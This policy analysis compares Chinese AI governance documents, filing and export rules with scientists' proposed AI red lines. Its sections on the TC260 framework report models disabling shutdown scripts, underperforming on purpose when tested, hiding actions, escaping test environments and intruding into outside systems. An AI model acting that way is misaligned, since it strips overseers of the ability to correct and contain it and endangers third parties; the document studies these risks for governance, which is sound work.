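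The officials who heard about the red lines in Beijing in March 2024 "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Polite enthusiasm at a meeting is weak evidence of policy, especially when the organisers report it. The documents Chinese authorities have written since then are better evidence, and the most detailed is the AI Safety Governance Framework.

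### Who issues the framework, and does it bind anyone?

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version of the framework every September since 2024. The first, dated 9 September 2024, was written to implement the Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a copy from SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency, reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guided the work and that one of CAC's technical centres helped draft the text.

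TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is non-binding guidance. According to its preface, its aim is to build consensus on how to prevent and manage AI risks. Ignoring it would not in itself break the law, though a developer that did so might well break one of the separate rules on AI services.

According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, the framework leads to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to the way companies grade their own risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, similarly read version 2.0 as a roadmap for standards. Some of those standards may bind companies. Chinese authorities have begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

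### What each version added on loss of control

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out AI one day obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, calls this the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese AI safety framework. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) discussed the passage within days of the release. The scenario was remote, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the document to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

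Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in the intelligence of AI systems could be a trigger, after which they might gather resources, copy themselves and seek power. It also introduced a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to risks that threaten human survival. In another commentary on the site, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in how China thinks about governing AI, according to China Daily. Neither commentary is policy, but the CAC published both, so it presumably did not object to their interpretations.

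Version 3.0 differs in tone because TC260 now describes things that have already happened. One box covers models that were told to shut down but rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. Other models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of their test environment to get better scores and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 attributes all this to industry reports and names no company, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 break-in by escaped OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

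The preface to version 3.0 also warns that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own development. TC260 wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of this self-improvement will exceed what humans can predict and control. The principle on loss of control now specifically mentions the behaviour of agents. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times.

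Most of the other additions also concern agents. According to OhmyNews, an appendix on managing them recommends giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and having a person approve high-risk operations. It also recommends that operators cancel a retired agent's credentials and end any processes still running. Ending those processes would help slightly against self-replication, since a copy could survive in a forgotten one.

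### The five lines compared with official texts

| Red line | Closest official wording | Issued by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | AI might copy itself after a leap in intelligence (2.0); self-improvement calls for vigilance (3.0) | TC260 | Exceeds |
| Power seeking | AI should "always remain under human control" (July 2026); similar principle in 3.0 | Xi Jinping; TC260 | Tracks, in general terms |
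| Weapons | Misuse of AI could help malicious actors gain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (1.0) | TC260 | Exceeds, except on existing treaty duties |
| Cyberattack | An agent might form the intention to attack and carry out the attack by itself (3.0) | TC260 | Exceeds |
| Deception | Models might deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities (3.0) | TC260 | Exceeds |

Official Chinese texts name the dangers behind all five of the scientists' red lines, so policy matches the proposal if naming the same danger counts as agreement. But the scientists asked for absolute limits, whereas TC260 recommends grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is used, then choosing measures to match. OhmyNews counts five grades.

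These two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same system. Suppose an agent copies itself without permission on an isolated test machine. A regulator who grades risks might reasonably rate this as low risk, but give the same behaviour the highest rating in a power grid's control system. Both would be unacceptable under the Beijing red line, because no human approved the copy.

The general principles of version 3.0 of the framework include commitments to study "consensus norms" for catastrophic AI risks and to act promptly on risks to human survival and development. These commitments fall short of accepting a list of red lines, but a future international agreement on red lines would not contradict the framework.

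**Power seeking** is the only line that I would expect a Chinese official to sign without much discussion, if "unduly" stayed undefined.

Both the Party's top leadership and TC260 say that AI must always remain under human control, with no exception for useful systems. A system that gathered power for itself would plainly break this rule. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese policy still matches the red line only in general terms, because no official text cited here defines how much power or influence would be too much.

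It is harder to tell whether Chinese policy accepts the line on **replication or improvement**. Officials are clearly concerned about both, but the framework also makes promoting innovation the "first priority", and AI that helps to build better AI is an obvious source of innovation. These aims need not conflict, because the scientists would allow a system to improve itself with explicit human approval and help. A laboratory that uses AI to design its next model could therefore stay within the line as long as people make the decisions. This is harder to judge when approval becomes a formality, and neither the scientists nor TC260 says how much human involvement is enough.

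TC260's first framework named knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical **weapons** as a misuse risk. The government's white paper on arms control, a higher-ranking document, is narrower. It discusses how AI and dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) could create new risks when combined, but not other ways AI could help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. China is already bound by part of the red line because it is a party to both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions. The new part is a ban on AI that helps people design such weapons, and official policy recognises that risk but goes no further.

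The **cyberattack** line may be the hardest for any government to accept, since some systems may already be over it. TC260 reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks on their own in research and testing. The scientists' line covers what a system can do, so a government that adopted it might have to act against models that companies are already selling. Officials can avoid this problem by talking about how models behave instead. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India. Chinese models raise this concern as well as American ones. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the British AI Security Institute's test environment, The Straits Times reports.

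The official diagnosis comes closest to the scientists' on **deception**. Like the scientists, TC260 concludes that models which hide their abilities from evaluators make safety tests less trustworthy. But it presents this as a challenge for evaluation, whereas a red line would bar the release of any model that did this.

Regular testing also seems to be missing. In a state television report carried in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China urgently needs routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails. Another expert in the report described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If the mandatory standard for agents required these checks and barred any agent that deceived its testers, policy would match the scientists' red line on deception,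 at least for agents.

### What leaders have said about human control

Chinese leaders and diplomats have talked about human control of AI since before the first dialogue. In July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Zhang was stating a principle, but the Oxford signatories, who asked for a similar shutdown power three months later, wanted a legal duty on operators.

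In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than any of the red lines. It concerns which decisions people may delegate to machines, so a country could follow it while its companies trained models that deceive their testers.

In January 2026, Xi raised the danger of loss of control at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. In July, in his keynote speech at the WAIC conference in Shanghai, he used the term for AI specifically. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, identifies this as his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI. Xi also said that AI should always remain under human control and, as Kendra Schaefer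 of the consultancy Trivium China noted, called for new laws, technical monitoring and emergency response. Two months later, TC260's principle on loss of control used very similar language, which the committee probably took from the speech.

The Foreign Ministry addressed the subject on 15 September 2026, after researchers at the American developer Anthropic had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He also argued that the United Nations should take a leading role and said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone. Donald Trump had dismissed the same warnings as a scam the day before, so Guo had a good opportunity to make China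 look like the more responsible power. That makes his statement weaker evidence of what officials would accept at home, though not necessarily insincere.

### Do the Party and the scientists mean the same thing by control?

The scientists mainly worry about a system that pursues its own course and that people can no longer correct. Arcesati argues that the Party has a wider idea of control. Chinese policy has long called for AI to be "controllable" (可控), which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before Xi's speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay in which human control seemed to include preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI. Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what its developers intend.

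The framework itself contains good evidence for her view. TC260's list of safety risks inherent to AI includes export controls by "individual countries" that cut off supplies of chips and software. TC260 also counts producing illegal information as a safety failure, and in China illegal information includes a good deal of political speech. OhmyNews adds ideological security, cognitive warfare and threats to cultural diversity to these concerns, and concludes that the Chinese government fears technology that escapes the order of the state and society. On this view, a chatbot that freely criticised the Party would be a control problem, even though it would not cross any of the five red lines.

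A Chinese official who uses the word 失控, "loss of control", may not mean what the scientists mean by it. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the centre that Fu Ying directed at the time of the Venice meeting, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In ordinary use, it can mean that a thing fails to work according to set rules or people's wishes, or that people have lost the ability to manage it. A model that invents a legal case is out of control only in the first sense, while the scientists are worried about the second.

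China's priorities give Arcesati's argument some more support. AI Safety in China reports that a large state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. The newsletter's previous issue found that new official guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, and that a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law creates no legal requirements. TC260's 90-page report on agents mostly concerns data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. However, AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

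The main evidence against her argument appeared after she made it. Version 3.0 lists insufficient alignment during training as one reason models fail to absorb safety rules. Alignment researchers worry about models that disable their own shutdown scripts or fail tests on purpose, and these behaviors have nothing to do with censorship or foreign chips. So by September 2026 at least one official body was using "control" in the scientists' sense, though it may also have meant other things by it. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, thinks Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them, according to Outlook India.

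The Party's idea of control probably includes the scientists' concern along with several others. TC260's technical texts show this fairly clearly. Xi's speech is harder to interpret, because he could have meant the narrow problem, the wide one or both. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change in how seriously leaders take safety, and links it to Chinese models catching up with American ones. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and points out that China still requires little of developers of general-purpose models.

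The wider meaning could still cause problems. Testers have limited time, and a regulator that cares about both political content and deception may have them spend most of it on political content, which is easier to check and has more immediate consequences for officials. If China and the United States both promised to keep AI under human control, each could keep the promise as it understood it without addressing the other's main concern.

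### Red lines in the work of state-backed bodies

Some Chinese institutions outside the government have gone much further than TC260. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which is not a state body, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets an explicit red line for each risk, marking an intolerable level, and a lower yellow line that serves as an early warning. Under the framework, developers can deploy models below the yellow line normally. Models between the two lines need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

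The laboratory then tested 18 models against these thresholds. None crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) crossed it for self-replication or strategic deception. The researchers could not rule out that most models also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are out of date, and the intrusions that TC260 described in 2026 suggest that newer models would pose a greater cyberattack risk.

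This framework is the closest Chinese counterpart to the scientists' proposals, and its yellow lines serve much the same purpose as the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement. But it is not official policy, and it is not really independent of the dialogues, since the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting that same month and people from both institutions signed the meeting's statement. The framework is evidence that red lines can be made testable in China, but weaker evidence that the government wants them.

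The companies' own promises are much weaker. In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance issued voluntary safety commitments, which 17 Chinese companies endorsed, according to Concordia AI. The alliance's secretariat is at CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy. CAICT then led work on an expanded version of the commitments for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA launched the expanded version at WAIC on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, at a session that Yao, Bengio and Hinton attended.

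CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) contains seven commitments. Companies promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, test models with red teams before releasing or updating them, protect their data and infrastructure, and tell the public about their models' limits and risks. They also promise to study the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and to cooperate internationally, two commitments added since 2024. Each company sets its own "realistic" risk baselines, and the framework sets no threshold at which a company must stop.

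The commitments also don't mention self-replication, power seeking, deception by models or loss of control. A company could keep all seven promises and still release a model that crossed several of the red lines. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT had just signed the Shanghai statement, which calls for verifiable red lines, when the head of their academy, Yu Xiaohui, led the launch of commitments that contain no such red lines. CAICT said it would follow up with public disclosures and testing, which could make the promises more meaningful if it publishes each company's results.

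## Do the calls for model registration and limits on open-weight releases fit Chinese policy?

The calls fit Chinese policy better than they did in 2023, but still only loosely. Chinese companies have to file the AI services they offer to the public, and since October 2026 they have also had to register exports of the most advanced AI technology. Neither requirement applies to a dangerous model that a company trains and uses only inside China. Beijing promotes open-weight releases, while the London signatories want governments to be able to delay them. Beijing's newest rules could give officials that power.

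### How China's filing system works

The rules are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services). Seven government bodies, including the industry, education and public security ministries, issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They are binding on companies, unlike TC260's safety framework.

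The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. Two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解 and 赵 (2023), explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that Article 17 requires a filing only for services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. This wording is vague, but a chatbot that anybody can ask about politics would presumably qualify, while a tool that removes the background from photographs might not.

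The procedure is roughly this:

1. The provider carries out a security assessment of its service.
2. It applies through the local office of the cyberspace regulator.
3. If the application succeeds, the national regulator, the CAC, completes the filing and announces it.
4. The provider displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them. If the details change or the service closes, it has to update or cancel the filing.

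A company that just builds on someone else's filed model, for instance through an API (a connection that lets one program use another), deals only with the local office. Chinese regulators call this second procedure 登记, which also translates as "registration". It has little to do with the scientists' proposal, since the CAC already knows about the underlying model.

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms national security or the country's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography. Providers must also guard against discrimination and respect intellectual property. Article 4 has no provision on models that copy themselves, deceive their testers or help someone design a pathogen.

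A national standard adds more detailed safety requirements, including procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology*, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

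Distributors do some of the enforcement. 解 and 赵 report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because, it said, they lacked the licences China requires. The Interim Measures had not yet taken effect, so the store relied on earlier rules about synthetic media. Removing apps is an effective way to police public products, but it doesn't cover models that developers use only internally.

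By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC added 133 services in September and October, including three that run on phones and one designed for humanlike interaction. The regulator's count rose from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at the end of 2025 at 748.

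### Would filing catch a dangerous model inside a company?

The calls for model registration and limits on open-weight releases almost certainly do not fit Chinese policy. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations and gave only its own engineers access, it would have nothing to file, even if the model wrote effective malicious code and copied itself to another machine in tests. If the company later launched a weaker version as a public chatbot, the filing would cover the chatbot but not the original model.

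Under the Beijing signatories' proposal, the authorities would have known about the run from the start, whereas under the Chinese rules they might not hear of the model until the company launched a product or the model attacked someone else's computers.

The two systems differ mainly in what triggers them. Filing depends on a service's audience and its possible influence on public opinion, whereas the registration the scientists propose depends on a model's size or capability. The 1,245 entries on the CAC's list reflect its use in supervising consumer products. A regulator would need a much shorter list to track the few models that could contribute to a catastrophe.

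The exemption was deliberate. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, another Han Kun analysis, explain that regulators made the exemption explicit after public comments on an April 2023 draft. It relieved developers of compliance work while they were still building a model, and reassured companies that wanted to use AI in their own offices. The scientists' call to register training runs and internal models therefore diverges from policy. The divergence is fairly mild, though, because officials were writing rules for public content at the time, not deciding whether a laboratory should have to report a model that could escape its control.

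The filing system could still be useful if Beijing wanted the kind of registration the scientists call for. The CAC already has a legal basis for demanding assessments before a service goes public, and it has local offices that receive applications. Adding a compute threshold would probably be easier than creating a new regulator, although the CAC would need staff who could judge more than a model's answers to political questions.

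### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the changes leave the gap open. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, describes it as a foundation for governing AI. But AI Safety in China found that the law's new clause on AI creates no legal requirements, so a developer with a dangerous internal model has no new duty.

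A general AI law could go further, but it seems some way off. The Straits Times reported that Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Research usually comes before a draft, and Sun is a diplomat who would not be writing the law.

The rules for AI agents come closer to the scientists' concerns. The joint guidelines of May 2026 list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system weaknesses. Developers who followed them could make an unfiled internal agent less dangerous, but the government still wouldn't know it exists. Authorities are still drafting a mandatory standard for agents, which might do more if it also covers agents that companies use internally.

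Testing is still mostly the developer's job. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and envisage that evaluation bodies and security researchers will test open models. Neither provision requires independent testing of the most capable models before release. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in DigiChina's forum on Xi's July speech, expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. If she is right, these changes would close part of the gap for public models.

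Incident reporting has progressed even less. Xi's speech and the chair's statement from the same conference call for risk warnings and emergency response. These would work better if developers had to report near misses, but neither the speech nor the statement requires them to.

### A compute threshold, but only for exports

The most important change came on 16 October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. For large models, the ministries drafted thresholds much like those the scientists had in mind. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a model's core technology would fall under the controls in any of three cases:

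- the model reaches 10²⁶ computing operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it meets a test for being among the most advanced in the world

The third test is a top-ten place on relevant leaderboards, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The core technology includes weights, important checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), source code and training methods.

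The new catalogue was still a draft in mid-November, but a temporary requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on the day of the announcement. A company must register before it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The requirement also covers deals already in progress. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for interim registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and interprets it as a way to gather data before officials decide what to license.

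Chinese officials therefore now use a kind of registration for very large models, which they did not when the scientists first asked for it. But it serves a different purpose. Exporters decide for themselves whether the duty applies, and mainly report who is sending and receiving the technology, its destination and use, and the expected value of the deal, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The main items do not include safety tests, so an official could learn from the form that a company plans to license a huge model to a customer in Brazil, but not whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

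The table compares the three systems for a model that is above the thresholds. The scientists' column combines the Oxford and Beijing proposals.

| What the company does | Filing under the Interim Measures | Export rules of October 2026 | The scientists' registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model in China | Exempt | Do not apply | Required |
| Uses it only internally, in China | Exempt | Do not apply | Required |
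| Sells API access only to customers abroad | Does not apply | Outside the proposed controls | Required |
| Licenses the weights to a foreign company | Does not apply | Registration now; licence under the draft | Required |
| Publishes the weights | Probably does not apply until someone offers a public service in China | Registration in practice; automatic licence under the draft | Required, including for copies |
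| Launches a chatbot in China | Required, after a security assessment | Do not apply | Required |

The row on API access shows that a model can have many users and still fall outside both Chinese systems. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which reprints the Commerce Ministry's answers to questions about the draft, confirms that access through an API, website or app would not count as exporting a large model. This makes sense if the aim is to keep technology in China, because customers who only send questions to a model never receive its weights, but a criminal could still use that access to plan a cyberattack.

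### Does China's promotion of open source conflict with the scientists' demands?

There is a reasonable case that limits on open-weight releases conflict with Chinese policy. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for cross-border open-source communities and lower barriers to using and developing AI. In the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), reproduced by the news site Jiemian, the hosts described open source as a vital path to inclusive AI. The London signatories want governments to hold back some of the most capable open-weight models, at least for a while, which would make poorer countries wait longer for the technology Beijing has promised to share.

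Beijing also has self-interested reasons to keep models open. Schaefer noted that Xi repeated China's commitment to open source in July 2026, and thinks the popularity of Chinese models offers a rare opportunity to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Developers also promote open weights for security, because defenders can inspect and adapt the models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Delaying the release of such models could also slow defenders' response to an attack.

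Official texts do not, however, support releasing everything. One aim of the 2025 Action Plan is to "clarify and implement the technical safety guidelines for open-source communities". It also limits the open flow of resources to "non-sensitive" technology. An official who wanted to restrict a model with dangerous biological knowledge could argue, without contradicting the plan, that its weights were sensitive.

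In the 2026 statement, the hosts dropped the safety guidelines from the open-source passage and instead encouraged people to develop open-source ecosystems "in a responsible manner". They also wanted to respect companies' independent choices, which would protect a company that closes its models as much as one that publishes them. Separately, they asked leading AI companies to fit large language models with "necessary guardrails" and deploy frontier models safely. They did not exempt open-weight models from this request, but they also did not explain how the guardrails would stay in place once users could remove them.

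The London signatories did not ask governments to ban open weights, and they noted that delays need not be permanent. A country could promote open source in general and still delay releasing one model for three months while hospitals and power companies fixed the weaknesses the model had found.

On balance, the demand for delayed release goes further than official policy but does not contradict it. Chinese officials accept that open releases need some safety rules, and none of the texts discussed here rejects testing or delay. But a reference to guidelines is much weaker than a legal power to postpone a release, and neither conference text sets a threshold, specifies who would test models or gives anyone the right to refuse a release.

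The London demand to filter dangerous biological data fits Chinese policy more easily. TC260's first framework, released in September 2024, already advised developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. That guidance is non-binding and applies to models in general. The ministries have also proposed prohibiting the export of certain techniques for modifying pathogens, according to the National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The proposal concerns biotechnology rather than training data, but the danger is similar.

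The Oxford signatories' call for people to register copies of open models is the demand that conflicts most clearly with Chinese policy. A company that adapts a downloaded model and offers it as a public chatbot in China may have to file its service, but someone who runs a copy privately is exempt. The draft export rules would also stop applying to technology once it is in the public domain. Registration of copies would be the hardest demand to enforce anywhere, since a government cannot easily find a copy on a private server.

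### Could Beijing hold back a release?

In July 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best models. The Commerce Ministry had spent about a month discussing the limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which retells the Reuters account. The limits might have covered closed models, open-weight models and unreleased versions. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who did not know whether or when the limits would take effect.

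The October draft is milder than those reports suggested. Publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, and the ministry says companies could in most cases export as soon as they report. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) reports, citing a social media account run by the state broadcaster, that officials had consulted leading companies and revised an earlier draft. Two lawyers quoted there said several of the companies' concerns had influenced the result. The account has an obvious interest in calming foreign users, but its claims are consistent with the exemptions the ministry announced.

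An automatic licence is meant to avoid delay, so it is nearly the opposite of a delayed release. But a company would still need a licence to publish a powerful model, and officials could later attach conditions. If they made the licence depend on the results of a cyber test, China would have most of what the London signatories asked for. The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute was less sure how much freedom companies would keep. He told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice, Shivam reports.

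Beijing's motives also matter, because a government worried about safety would restrict different models than a government worried about competitors would. Rebecca Arcesati wrote after the July reports that it was unclear whether the restrictions came from concern about alignment or from fear of losing technology. The Commerce Ministry has since given a safety reason for part of the draft, a proposed ban on exporting technology that lets AI generate and alter malicious code. The ministry said non-state actors could use this technology to attack critical infrastructure. The London signatories gave almost the same warning six months earlier, though this doesn't show that they influenced the ministry.

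The rest of the evidence suggests that Beijing is more worried about losing technology. In the July talks, officials discussed punishing theft or leaks of AI systems under national security law and restricting who could invest in Chinese start-ups, neither of which would make a model safer. A leaderboard ranking is a better measure of how competitive a model is than of how dangerous it is. The draft is also stricter on models trained on data the state considers important, and it would ban exports of models trained on core data, the most sensitive category. These rules could cover a harmless model but miss a dangerous one that falls below the thresholds.

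### Have companies with signatories changed how they release models?

There is no clear case of a company limiting its open-weight releases after its leaders signed statements. Zhipu is the best test, since two of its leaders signed. The company, now known internationally as Z.ai, was still releasing open-weight models in 2026, including GLM-5.2, though it may have tested them more carefully or filtered their training data. There is too little evidence on ByteDance, StepFun and RealAI to draw a conclusion.

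Accusing these companies of breaking a promise would be unfair, because none of them is known to have had a signatory in Oxford or London, where the groups made their demands about open models. Zhipu's signatories in Beijing and Venice did support showing that a powerful model is safe before release, but mainly as a government requirement. A company that delayed a release on its own would lose customers to rivals that didn't.

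DeepSeek and MiniMax registered with the Commerce Ministry in October 2026 and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, the state broadcaster reported six days after the registration requirement took effect. They are the only companies known to have registered, and no one from either is on the first four lists of signatories.

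## Does Beijing support the kind of international body the scientists describe?

Beijing supports an international AI organisation, and in July 2026 it signed an agreement to set one up in Shanghai. But Chinese officials want the organisation mainly to help poorer countries get and use AI, whereas the scientists want a body that holds every government to minimum safety rules. Both proposals involve bringing governments together and sharing information about threats. They conflict most clearly over whether a country should have to pass a safety audit before its companies can sell AI abroad.

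The scientists also want penalties, international audits of governments, and verification between states. In the four main policy texts, Chinese officials neither support nor reject any of these. They may have taken a position elsewhere, and leaving a subject out of a diplomatic text does not mean refusing to discuss it.

### How the official position developed

The Foreign Ministry issued its Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, the last day of the Oxford meeting and eleven days before the scientists released their statement. In the Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), the ministry "actively" supports discussions within the United Nations framework on creating an international institution to coordinate major questions of AI development, safety and governance. The Oxford signatories asked only for a "coordination process", so Beijing went slightly further than they did on whether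 there should be an international body.

Promising to discuss an institution commits China to very little. The ministry also set conditions that would restrict almost any institution the discussions produced. It wants international governance to develop gradually and by consensus, with full respect for differences in national policy. Under a strict consensus rule, a government could block a finding against itself.

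The ministry mentions sovereignty when it discusses supplying AI to other countries. It says suppliers should obey the receiving country's laws and accept its jurisdiction, and nobody should use superior technology to interfere in another country's politics. It also says every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that create barriers to development. The likely target is the American controls on advanced chips, which the Biden administration had expanded a year earlier.

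Nine months later, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) dropped the word "institution" and advocated a global "mechanism", with the UN as the main channel. A mechanism could be a permanent organisation, but it could just as easily be an annual meeting. The declaration also added a plan for countries to share their practices in testing, assessing and certifying AI with international organisations and professional institutes. Each country would still write its own laws to suit its national conditions, so it could ignore what it learned. The declaration has nothing similar to the international audit that the scientists had proposed four months earlier in the Beijing statement.

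China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs went into more detail in the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. Officials want countries to share information about AI safety risks and threats and to develop an emergency response. They look to existing bodies for technical standards, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the International Organization for Standardization. They also ask the leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which would presumably let one country accept another's test results.

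These platforms are the closest official policy comes to the scientists' plans for international oversight. But the phrase is in a list of ways to help developing countries, between joint laboratories and training programmes, so officials probably meant assistance more than supervision. Another item, a "unified computing power standard system", might also be useful for safety. The ministry wants it for building data centres, but a common measure of computing power would make it easier for governments to apply the same registration threshold.

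The most recent text is the chair's statement from the July 2026 WAIC conference. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) dates it to 17 July, the opening day, so the Chinese hosts must have drafted it before most of the discussions took place. The statement is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wants, but not of what the other governments at the conference would accept.

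In the text Jiemian reproduced, the hosts call for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale" to stop terrorists and organised criminals from abusing AI. They also want countries to recognise one another's standards and to consider writing international trade rules for AI. Like the additions in 2024 and 2025, these proposals would make cooperation more practical without letting an international body judge a government.

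### What China's support for the United Nations amounts to

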